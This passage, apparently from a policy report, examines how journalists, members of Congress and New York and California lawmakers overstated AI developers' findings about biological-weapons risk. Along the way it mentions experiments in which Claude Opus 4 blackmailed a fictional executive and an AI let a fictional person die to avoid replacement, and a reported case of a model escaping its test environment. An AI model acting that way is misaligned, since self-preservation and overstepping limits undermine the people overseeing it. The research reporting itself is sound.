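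Live Science's *OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can control your PC to do tasks* reported that company representatives had said the agent has "high biological and chemical capabilities". The lowercase "h" makes OpenAI's technical term look like an ordinary description, and the article doesn't mention the missing evidence. It expresses uncertainty only about the consequence, saying that these capabilities "potentially" allow the agent to help create weapons.

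In the headline of *GPT Agent*, the science site Hayadan reported that OpenAI "tried to develop a biological weapon" to test whether its AI was dangerous. This describes an attempt to make a weapon, but OpenAI had asked scientists to put questions and computer tasks to the model.

### GPT-5 and the label's afterlife

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, three weeks after the agent. The introduction to the GPT-5 system card repeated the July wording almost exactly for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers.

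Later in the card, OpenAI wrote more specifically that "the model remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability", and that it was using the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates. "No definitive evidence" leaves open whether the model has crossed the threshold, but a model that "remains on the cusp" has not crossed it. OpenAI also justified the label mainly by what GPT-5's successors might do, whereas it had justified ChatGPT agent's label by a series of small gains.

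The test results fit that explanation. SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had said in June was below High.

| SecureBio's test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
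| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | Not reported |

GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on three of the four tests and slightly higher on the other. On OpenAI's new test of faults in unpublished laboratory protocols, it beat o3 by one percentage point. Yet only GPT-5 had the High label. A reader who took the label as a measure of ability would conclude that GPT-5 could do something dangerous that o3 could not, and these results don't support that. Both models did much better than the human experts, so OpenAI may have underestimated o3. But in that case the new label would reflect a change in OpenAI's caution more than a change in its models.

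The reported reason for the label had changed again by 2026. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 as high-risk because it "could help users with limited education" make biological hazards. OpenAI had publicly said that it applied the label to prepare for later versions and that GPT-5 did not yet have this ability. The newspaper may have had internal documents that made stronger claims than the system card. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn.

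Axios had already simplified the story of ChatGPT agent in December 2025. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* said that OpenAI had issued a similar warning about bioweapons in June and had then released an agent "which did indeed rate 'high' on its risk levels". Axios correctly explained that High is the second-highest level, but "did indeed" presents the July label as confirmation of the June forecast.

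In the same article, Axios quoted OpenAI's new warning that it was "planning and evaluating as though" any new model might reach the High level in cybersecurity, but wrote in its headline that the models "likely pose" a high risk. Bloomberg's headline that same day, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025), kept the company's "as though."

OpenAI decided to treat the agent as High without having found in tests that it met the threshold. The label therefore couldn't show that the June forecast had come true, and Axios' later account of the summer was wrong.

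## What did witnesses and members of Congress make of these statements?

On September 17, 2024, five days after OpenAI released o1-preview, William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee what the new model could do. Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years and had resigned that February, worried that the company was not preparing adequately for more advanced systems. His account of o1's biology result was more accurate than most of that week's headlines. In two House hearings in 2025, speakers discussed AI and biological weapons but hardly mentioned the developers' safety documents.

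### Saunders on o1

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) described o1 as "capable of helping experts in planning to reproduce a known biological threat", which keeps all three limits in OpenAI's finding. The wording is so close to the o1 system card that Saunders had probably read it, but he did not name a source. He had left OpenAI seven months before the release and did not claim to have seen the tests, though a listener might have taken his remark as inside confirmation of the result because the hearing's title included "Insiders' Perspectives".

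He also described o1 in his own words as "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk". This is fair for OpenAI's models, since o1 was the first that the company had rated "medium" in this category. But taken literally, it is a claim about every developer's systems, which OpenAI's rating could not support. "Steps towards" is also an interpretation, because it implies that o1 is on a path to something worse, though OpenAI suggested something similar in its December card.

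Saunders did use the phrase "novel biological weapons" one sentence earlier in his testimony, but he was referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and thought someone could plausibly build one in as little as three years. He linked o1 only to known threats. The technology site Decrypt extended the o1 finding to new threats in its report on the hearing, perhaps because the two sentences are adjacent.

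Saunders made the same distinction when senators questioned him, according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, had read a complaint by Jan Leike, Saunders's former manager, that OpenAI was not on course to solve its safety problems. Saunders said the company was not ready for "high risk models under the preparedness framework", meaning models that could "actually start to assist novices in creating biological weapons". He was talking about models that did not exist yet, which fits OpenAI's own view of o1.

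Saunders brought up o1 mainly to argue for stricter testing. He told the subcommittee that developers without rigorous tests might miss "this kind of dangerous capability", and that OpenAI had repeatedly put the speed of deployment ahead of rigor. The o1 result does not support that complaint well, because OpenAI had tested for the ability, found it and published the finding. But it does illustrate his more general point that nobody outside the company would have known about the ability if OpenAI had not tested for it.

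The senators asked about election deepfakes, watermarks, journalists' pay and protection for whistleblowers, but none asked about the biology result or what "medium" meant. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised the idea behind the Preparedness Framework but said others had raised concerns about how well the company could comply with it. Blumenthal came closest to the subject in his closing remarks, when he compared AI with research that makes viruses more dangerous to learn how to fight them. He called the two analogous but "not the same".

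The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* records an earlier forecast to senators by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In July 2023, he testified that extrapolating two to three years ahead suggested a "substantial risk" of AI enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

### DeepSeek and the questions a model will answer

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified on June 25, 2025, to the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Much of the discussion concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. Anthropic had run some of its national security tests on R1 and on an updated version from May, R1-0528. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) reported that "unlike Claude, the R1 models were uninhibited" and rarely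 refused questions about biological weapons, even when the person asking was clearly malicious.

Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan did not speak at the hearing but sent Clark questions afterwards. She began one by repeating his testimony that R1 could answer questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, but in the next sentence she wrote that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests".

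Anthropic asked R1-0528 and two Claude 4 models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which experts had rated as concerning. By Anthropic's count, R1-0528 refused 4, while the Claude models refused 13 and 12 and answered the rest. Anthropic expected a model to refuse at least 50% of such questions, and one of its own models met that standard exactly.

Clark's phrase "unlike Claude" invited the misreading, since it suggests that Claude refuses whatever R1 answers. Stevens may also have been thinking only of requests with an obviously malicious purpose. Claude might well refuse nearly all of those, though Clark gave no separate figures for them. But the figures for the 24 questions were already in the testimony that Stevens was restating, in the same paragraph as "uninhibited". Clark's reply that September, in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), repeated the three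 numbers without pointing out that they contradicted the question.

Clark did correct a more important impression. When Stevens asked how urgent the threat was from models "like DeepSeek-R1 that lack safeguards", he replied that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks", although they often complied with harmful requests. The scores in his June testimony show how large the difference in ability was.

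| Model | Released | Score for designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, out of 100 | Refusals on 24 questions about weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | About 17 | Not given |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | About 22 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Over 80 | 12 or 13 |

To be dangerous, a model must be capable and must also answer harmful questions rather than refuse them. A model that answers every question badly gives a would-be attacker little beyond what a search engine offers, and may waste the attacker's time. A very capable model that refuses half of a set of dangerous questions still answers the other half. It isn't obvious from these figures alone that R1-0528 was the greater risk, even though it refused far less often. The figures don't account for Anthropic's other protections, such as the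 separate filters on Claude Opus 4, or for the fact that anyone could download R1 and remove whatever refusals it had.

In Clark's results, R1 did better than the newest Claude models on the hardest questions from one test about biological weapons, and all of them did better than human experts. Clark called this an interesting exception but did not explain it. If the test counted refusals as wrong answers, Claude's caution would have lowered its score, but Clark did not say how Anthropic handled refusals.

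These details make it hard to defend Clark's claim, in his opening statement to the committee, that DeepSeek's systems "exhibit the same risks" as American ones but without the measures that companies like Anthropic apply. The claim is reasonable if he meant the same kinds of risk. But a listener would more likely have understood him to mean risks of the same size, and Anthropic had scored R1-0528 at about a quarter of Sonnet 4's level on the pandemic tests. Clark was more careful in his written answer to Representative Seth Moulton in September, which said that "most" American models include guardrails and that Chinese ones "often" lack basic safeguards.

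Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it competes with DeepSeek and Clark was asking Congress to tighten controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. He argued that tests like these should stay private so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. That is sensible, but it meant the committee had to rely on a competitor's account of the scores. Clark acknowledged part of the problem, writing that the government had more national security expertise than Anthropic and should develop tests that everyone accepts.

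### What Clark left out

Less than five weeks before the hearing, Anthropic had announced that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. Clark did not mention this in his written testimony, spoken answers or September replies. He told the committee that as AI systems improve at science they also "become good at the dangerous parts of science", and that Anthropic had found it could mitigate the risks "through careful testing and controls".

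That statement is compatible with the announcement, because the ASL-3 safeguards are controls of this kind, but it is much more reassuring. A member of Congress who heard only Clark would have learned that the danger was under control at American companies and out of control at Chinese ones. Clark, the company's head of policy, did not mention its uncertainty, which several journalists had retold as a finding of danger.

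Clark did discuss Opus 4, but as the model that had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in an experiment. Members were far more interested in the blackmail. Representative Neal Dunn, who had read about it in Clark's newsletter, asked whether to worry that a computer could turn on its owner. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, raised a second experiment, in which an AI let a fictional person die to avoid being replaced. Clark answered that the company puts its models in extreme situations to study them. Krishnamoorthi asked him to drop those conditions, replying, "So the answer is yes".

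Krishnamoorthi's staff had also tested whether Claude and DeepSeek would write a blog post promoting eating disorders. Claude refused and DeepSeek wrote one. Clark responded that DeepSeek tests its models for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that". Clark's claim was too sweeping, since DeepSeek's R1-0528 had refused 4 of Anthropic's 24 weapons questions.

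The rest of the hearing contained very little about biology, according to the transcript in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, warned that AI systems without guardrails "have the potential to" develop "incurable super viruses". He had just been describing superintelligence, a theoretical technology that he thought might arrive within several years, but because he used the present tense, the warning could easily be quoted as a claim about existing chatbots. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many" of the members, then asked about the location of data centers.

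Representative Ro Khanna came closest to the subject of system cards when he asked whether the law should require outside verification of high-risk systems, even if the verifiers only checked a company against its own standards. Clark said voluntary agreements with the government already covered tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He thought it was too early to make testing compulsory because industry and government first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

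Nobody at this hearing or at the 2024 Senate hearing cited a system card on biological weapons, although one Senate witness, Margaret Mitchell, had helped introduce "model cards", the forerunners of system cards, when she worked at Google. Clark's September answers do link to the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but to support a point about government testing. Direct citations seem to be rare, but two hearings are too few to show how Congress generally uses these documents.

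### The December 2025 hearing on AI and biology

On December 17, 2025, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and biosecurity. One witness was Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security who co-wrote the 2024 paper that had reported OpenAI's GPT-4 results as not statistically significant.

Pannu (2025) was just as careful in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, presenting it as a finding that chatbots can provide accurate biological information, and as a possibility that some of it "could potentially enable a bad actor" to plan and carry out an attack. Pannu also told the subcommittee that some models outperformed expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, but did not at that time outperform experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Another test suggested that AI agents needed significant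 development before they could work as independent colleagues in computational biology.

The testimony distinguishes two kinds of AI that members of Congress often treat as one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude might enable more people to carry out an attack. Specialized biological models, which scientists use to design new molecules, learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Pannu was concerned that these models might eventually raise "the ceiling of harm", for example by helping someone design a new pandemic virus. Researchers had already used such a model to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and had made working versions in a laboratory. But Pannu wrote that current models had "significant performance limitations" and that more powerful systems "may enable" the design of new pandemic pathogens.

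Two sentences in Pannu's testimony could mislead a hurried reader. Pannu defined uplift by writing that it "increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack". Like OpenAI's definition of High, this explains a term, but on its own it looks like a report that the number has risen. Pannu also wrote that the latest chatbots "refuse queries related to biological weapons ideation and design". That is a fair account of what developers intend, but it mentions no exceptions, and Anthropic's count of 12 and 13 refusals out of 24 had shown six months earlier that such refusals were unreliable.

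The two most senior Democrats used their opening statements mainly to attack the Trump administration's record on public health. Frank Pallone, in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025), said the hearing was about how AI "might enable bad actors to develop bioweapons", which keeps the uncertainty and makes clear that people would develop the weapons. He then asked why Republicans could hold a hearing on "hypothetical future threats from AI" but not on the measles outbreak in at least 13 states. "Hypothetical" is a little weaker than Pannu's testimony, which listed several capabilities of current biological models that someone might misuse.

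Yvette Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was less exact about who would create a virus. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Clarke (2025) said the country was badly prepared for any pandemic, whether caused by a natural virus or "a virus created by Artificial Intelligence". This wording makes AI the creator, as Firstpost's headline about o1 did. But Clarke later referred to "AI threats of tomorrow", so a listener would not have concluded that an AI-made pandemic virus already existed.

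Both Democrats had a political reason to place the danger in the future. They complained that the majority was neglecting a present emergency, and the contrast worked only if the AI threat had not yet arrived. They may have hedged their statements as much to support that argument as to reflect a close reading of the evidence.

The Republican chairman, John Joyce, also a physician, emphasized AI's potential to help patients and said the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards were adequate. In the excerpts the majority published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, Republican members asked about early signs of misuse, rules for companies that make synthetic DNA, and how AI could strengthen biosecurity. Representative Dan Crenshaw thought the frightening uses of AI had already received plenty of attention and asked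 about "the good parts". None of these exchanges refers to a statement by OpenAI or Anthropic about a particular model. Pannu said that AI companies test their models for uplift and may voluntarily report the results to the government, but named no company or result there.

### Cantwell's "can design"

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, used much stronger wording at a 2026 Senate hearing on AI and telecommunications networks. She said that "AI can design viruses, toxins, biological weapons" and then spoke of entirely new pathogens that are difficult to detect and counter. The committee's press release, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, includes the remark but gives no source for it.

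Cantwell did not say that OpenAI had disclosed the biological ability, and nothing in the release connects the claim to a system card. The claim is therefore Cantwell's own, rather than a distortion of a developer's statement like the *Fortune* headline about ChatGPT agent. Someone reading quickly could still attribute it to OpenAI, because the sentence before it cites OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

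Part of Cantwell's sentence has support. The bacteriophage work shows that an AI model can design a virus, provided that "virus" includes one that infects only bacteria and that scientists build and test the design. That support does not extend to biological weapons. Pannu had treated new pandemic pathogens as a possibility for future systems, and a weapon requires much more than a design. Cantwell also leaves out the people who would have to do the work beyond the design.

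Cantwell argued that government scientists, not the companies, should lead the testing of powerful models. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, the witness who replied, agreed but neither confirmed nor questioned the claim about weapons. Cantwell's argument did not depend on that claim, since not knowing whether a model can help design a weapon is at least as good a reason for independent testing.

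The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, used wording that was much more restrained and better supported. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that "some researchers argue that AI may be repurposed and misused" to produce dangerous biological and chemical compounds.

### The open letter of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, security experts and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to pass a law on synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order custom DNA online, and many suppliers voluntarily check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer is legitimate. The signatories wanted Congress to require these checks, along with records that would let investigators trace a threat to its source.

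The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) states as fact that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory procedures in their own fields. It calls the evidence about what this means for present-day threats "genuinely mixed". It also warns of "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that has kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons "will meaningfully erode" as a barrier.

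The letter needed wording that people with very different opinions could sign. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed it alongside Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The letter says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", since scientists had recognized the weakness in the DNA supply chain decades earlier.

*Fortune*'s headline the next day reported that the executives had told lawmakers AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". The letter they signed had described the present danger as uncertain, but the headline dropped "real possibility" and changed "will" to "is", which presented the danger as already here. It also replaced acquiring knowledge with designing and creating a weapon. "Too easy" has no counterpart in the letter, which does not describe making a weapon as easy now or in the future.

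*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted the sentence about a "real possibility" in full, so anyone who read that far could see that the headline was too strong. But the article left out "genuinely mixed", the one phrase that directly contradicts the headline. It also added a *New York Times* report that public AI models can provide information on creating and spreading biological weapons. That report may have been accurate, but the executives had not told Congress this.

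Two other outlets had similar trouble with their headlines. The Deep Dive's headline is *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress About AI Creating Bioweapons*, and the article opens by saying that AI "is eroding" the barriers. A few paragraphs later, it gives the most accurate summary of the three, explaining that the letter "stops short of claiming an immediate threat" and quoting "genuinely mixed". The Decoder's headline, *AI can now coach amateur virologists and top tech leaders want Congress to act*, puts a claim about amateurs next to the executives' request. The letter compares AI with highly trained virologists and does not mention amateurs, so a reader might credit the executives with a claim they had not made.

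At least one member of Congress used the letter without strengthening its claims. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released a letter to the White House science office that cites the earlier letter and warns that, without adequate safeguards, malicious actors "could use advances in AI" to develop dangerous pathogens and biological weapons. Ossoff kept the word "could", specified that malicious actors would have to act, and made the danger conditional on the absence of safeguards that the signatories had asked Congress to supply.

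## How were the statements used to argue for state AI laws?

State lawmakers used the developers' safety documents much more directly than members of Congress did. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill requiring the largest AI developers to have safety plans. Its sponsors quoted an OpenAI system card to argue for it. In California, experts advising the governor listed statements by OpenAI and Anthropic as signs of growing risk. Supporters of a similar bill, SB 53, then quoted the experts.

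### New York and "on the cusp"

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. When it passed the State Senate on June 12, Gounardes told reporters that OpenAI had found its newest model could help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". He said in the same sentence that the model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). The release links to OpenAI's April system card for o3 and o4-mini.

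In the half about experts, Gounardes kept every limit that the *Financial Times* had dropped when it covered o1. The half about novices leaves out more. OpenAI had written that several tests indicated its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Gounardes dropped "meaningfully" and ended the phrase at "novices", so readers have to infer what the help is for. They will probably carry over "planning" from the first half, which is a smaller task than OpenAI's "create". "Found" is also a little firmer than "indicate". Gounardes didn't mention OpenAI's decision that neither model had reached High, but "on the cusp" implies it. Overall, the summary is fair, and the shortening did not consistently make the danger sound worse.

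Bores was less precise when speaking. In remarks to CNBC that appear in Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025), he said the same pathways that would let AI cure diseases would allow it to "build a bio weapon". His wording describes AI itself as building the weapon, though he was talking about the future and added that "you just want to be managing the risk of that potential". TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* ended the quotation at "bio weapon" and left out the remark about managing the risk.

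In an opinion piece that autumn, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores wrote that AI companies "acknowledge that their models could enable catastrophic harms, including engineered pandemics". The word "could" keeps the companies' uncertainty. He also cited research on whether chatbots help non-experts understand how to make pathogens. But after adding some examples of cyberattacks, he wrote that these "are not hypothetical scenarios" and "are playing out today". That may be true of the cyberattacks, but nobody he cited had reported an engineered pandemic.

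### What Altman said to the bankers

On July 31 the sponsors issued another release, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025). In the heading, they wrote "Sam Altman is Right" and called for the RAISE Act "to Prevent AI-Generated Bioweapons". In the first paragraph, they said that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that AI's ability to create biothreats was becoming "quite significant".

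Altman had been speaking on July 22 at a Washington conference on capital rules for large banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), an audience member asked what kept him up at night, and he described three "scary categories". In the first, an enemy of the United States obtains superintelligence before anyone else can defend against it, and uses it "to design a bioweapon", among other things. Altman said this would be hard to imagine "without significantly superhuman intelligence".

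He then said that the "bio capability" and cybersecurity capability of existing models were "getting quite significant". OpenAI continued to "flash the warning lights", he said, but the world was not taking it seriously.

Altman's claim about a bioweapon depended on a kind of AI that did not exist, and his claim about existing models did not mention a weapon. The sponsors combined the two. They had some justification, because he was answering a question about dangers and clearly did not mean that models were getting good at finding medicines. But "create biothreats" was their phrase, and "AI-Generated Bioweapons" went further by leaving out the person who would have to make the weapon.

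News From The States reported the same remarks and kept the condition, explaining that the scenario was hard to imagine without superhuman intelligence.

The sponsors also presented Altman as a supporter of regulation. Their statement begins, "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now." He had not said this at the conference. When Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked how regulators should allow for innovation, he replied that the government had "got to embrace this technology". Gounardes and Bores could fairly argue that his warning supported their bill, but they attributed their own conclusion to him.

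The release doesn't mention a better source, the system card for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had published two weeks earlier. The card contained a written statement about a product on sale, and it was the kind of document the bill was meant to guarantee.

By August the sponsors had stopped quoting Altman but kept the wording. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, credited "experts, international bodies, and the literal godfathers of AI" with warning that unchecked AI could produce bioweapons. The release also quoted a warning that the chance to set up effective rules for AI "may not remain open indefinitely", and linked to its source, a recent report that California's governor had commissioned.

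### California's evidence that the risk "has grown"

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic AI risks, in September 2024. He agreed that the state should act before a disaster, but wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked a working group of academics and policy experts for that analysis, so any claim about how the evidence was changing would matter to him.

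The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, 2025. In a section on what had changed since the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence of AI models contributing to CBRN weapons risks for novices "has grown, even since the release of the draft" in March. They added that companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps", then listed their evidence.

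| Evidence cited | Date | What the report took from it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research card | February 2025 | "Medium" for CBRN weapons | Help for experts, the same rating as o1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | February 2025 | A "substantial probability" that the next model may need ASL-3 safeguards | A forecast |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini card | April 2025 | Models "on the cusp" of helping novices | Closeness to a threshold |
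| Virology test of o3 | 2025 | Better than 94% of expert virologists | Skill at answering questions |
| Claude Opus 4 card | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out a need for the safeguards | An unsettled question |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card | 2025 | Passed an early warning level | Ability in cyberattacks, not biology |

Several of these statements do not show recent growth in the risk from novices. The two February cards came out before the March draft. OpenAI's "medium" rating was about experts, and o1 had received it before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The April warning was not new either, since OpenAI introduced it with the words "As we wrote in our deep research system card". Bommasani and colleagues quoted that sentence more completely than Gounardes did, including "meaningfully" and "known", but did not add that o3 was below the threshold.

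Demonstrating "capability jumps" also requires at least two scores, and the passage gives only one, the virology result. Jack Clark's testimony to Congress the following week provided better evidence because it showed a large rise in scores between successive Claude models.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the report that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because "it could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". The extra "not" makes this mean that the safeguards might be unnecessary, whereas Anthropic added them because they might be necessary.

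### Does "could not rule out" count as evidence?

A company's failure to rule out a danger is evidence of that danger if the company could rule it out for earlier models. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10% chance of being over a threshold before testing, and that the tests never clear a model that is over it and fail to clear 30% of those below it. Out of 100 such models, the company could not clear 37, made up of the 10 over the threshold and 27 of the 90 below it. A model that the company cannot clear therefore has a 10 in 37 chance of being over the threshold, or about 27%, up from 10% before testing.

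The failure to rule out the danger has nearly tripled the probability that the model is dangerous, but the model is still more likely to be safe than not. The increase would be smaller with tests that were worse at telling safe models from dangerous ones, and zero with tests that couldn't clear any model.

Anthropic had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February but could not clear Opus 4 in May, so Bommasani and colleagues were right to count the change as evidence. They said only that evidence was growing, which is a weaker claim than saying the models had become able to help novices.

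Elsewhere the report is even more careful, describing the evidence on biological attacks as "unclear but growing" and "inconclusive". It notes that some experts think such dangers are decades away while others expect large-scale harm within months. It also advises policymakers to ask what risk AI adds beyond older tools such as search engines. The whole report gives a fair picture, but the sentence with "has grown" was the easiest to quote on its own.

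### From the report to the bill

While State Senator Scott Wiener was waiting for Newsom's decision on his bill, SB 53, his office quoted that sentence in *What They Are Saying*, together with the one about capability jumps. The only change was to add "[including OpenAI and Anthropic]" after the mention of AI companies. The addition is accurate, since the report goes on to cite both. But the quotation stops just before the evidence, so readers see two company names and "concerning capability jumps" without "medium", "may require" or "could not rule out".

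Wiener's office introduced the quotation by writing that the most advanced AI companies "acknowledge" that their models "pose increasing risks of catastrophic damage" as they become more powerful. This is a reasonable broad description of what the companies believed, since they had written safety frameworks, but it overstates their findings on biology. OpenAI had said it was close to a threshold, and Anthropic had said it did not know whether it had crossed one.

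After the bill became law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) strengthened the claim again. In a November memo, it quoted the report's sentence and added that several companies "have stated their frontier models pose updated risks of enabling biological threats". The memo's links include *TIME*'s article about Opus 4, in which Jared Kaplan said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky.

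Wiener also left out a qualifier in his statement to lawmakers, which legislative staff included in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate. He wrote that the working group had "emphasized the growing evidence" for dangers such as biological attacks. The group's phrase was "unclear but growing evidence". A later analysis from the California Legislature repeats his version. The bill's co-sponsor, the Secure AI Project, kept "unclear" when it quoted the phrase in a letter printed a page after his statement. The project added that SB 53 would help "gather more evidence", which implies that the evidence is incomplete.

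*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, makes the boldest claim about biology and does not attribute it to any company. It says on page 13 that chatbots might "at least in theory" enable untrained people to create biological weapons. As support, it cites a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The students made nothing, and the analysis mentions no comparison group using a search engine.

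Four pages later, the writer dropped this doubt. The writer was answering the working group's question about what AI adds to older tools, and said without citing a source that a frontier model "can" guide a user in making "a previously unknown pathogen with deadly capabilities". This claim covers any user, a new threat and the whole task of making it, whereas OpenAI's warnings in 2025 had been limited to novices and known threats. The analysis does cite the Claude 4 system card, but only for the blackmail experiment.

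### What supporters and opponents could fairly conclude

For supporters, uncertainty was a reason to pass a disclosure law. If a company's own tests cannot rule out mass casualties, outsiders have good reason to want to see those tests, even if they don't yet know whether the danger is real. Bommasani and colleagues made this argument, writing that they favored policies that would produce more evidence because the existing evidence was "inconclusive." On this view, Wiener could have quoted "could not rule out" in full without weakening his case.

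The corresponding objection is that supporters presented a precaution as a finding. A legislator who believes AI companies have confirmed the danger may accept costs or demand restrictions that an unresolved question would not justify. The practice could also undermine the purpose of a transparency law, because a company that sees its caution quoted as an admission has a reason to write less next time.

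None of the opponents quoted in the two California analyses made this argument about biology. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, came closest when it complained that companies might face investigation over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". But its example was AI escaping human control, and it did not discuss the companies' biology tests. It also called many of the bill's scenarios hypothetical.

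Other business groups argued almost the reverse. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted the bill to also cover small developers because of the "very real risks" from their models, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. In New York, the leaders of Leading the Future, a political group funded by the AI industry, planned to spend millions opposing Bores's campaign for Congress. In the remarks Newsio quoted, they talked about politics and American leadership in AI and did not dispute his account of the risk.

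### What the laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, which can be part of a system card. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

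SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It excludes information that people could easily get in a similar form elsewhere. The duties apply whether or not a model can provide such assistance. A developer must publish its assessment whether it finds that a model is safe, finds that it is dangerous, or cannot tell. ARI complained that SB 53 requires too little, because it does not require a company that finds a catastrophic risk to reduce it.

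New York's act became law on December 19, as the sponsors announced in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). It resembles California's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates a state office to enforce the rules, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The detailed text is in a replacement bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. In it, lawmakers were more cautious than the sponsors' press releases had been, writing only that "there is concern" that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks".

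The version that the legislature passed in June included a ban that the replacement bill lacks. The law firm Willkie explained in *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (Willkie, 2025) that it barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that rule, the difference between "can" and "cannot rule out" might have decided a case. A court might have had to decide whether it was unreasonable to release a model like Claude Opus 4, with safeguards, when its developer did not know how dangerous it was.

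## Were the stronger versions true of the models?

A retelling can misstate what a developer said and still be true of the model. *Fortune* misreported OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT agent, but the agent may still have had the ability described in the headline.

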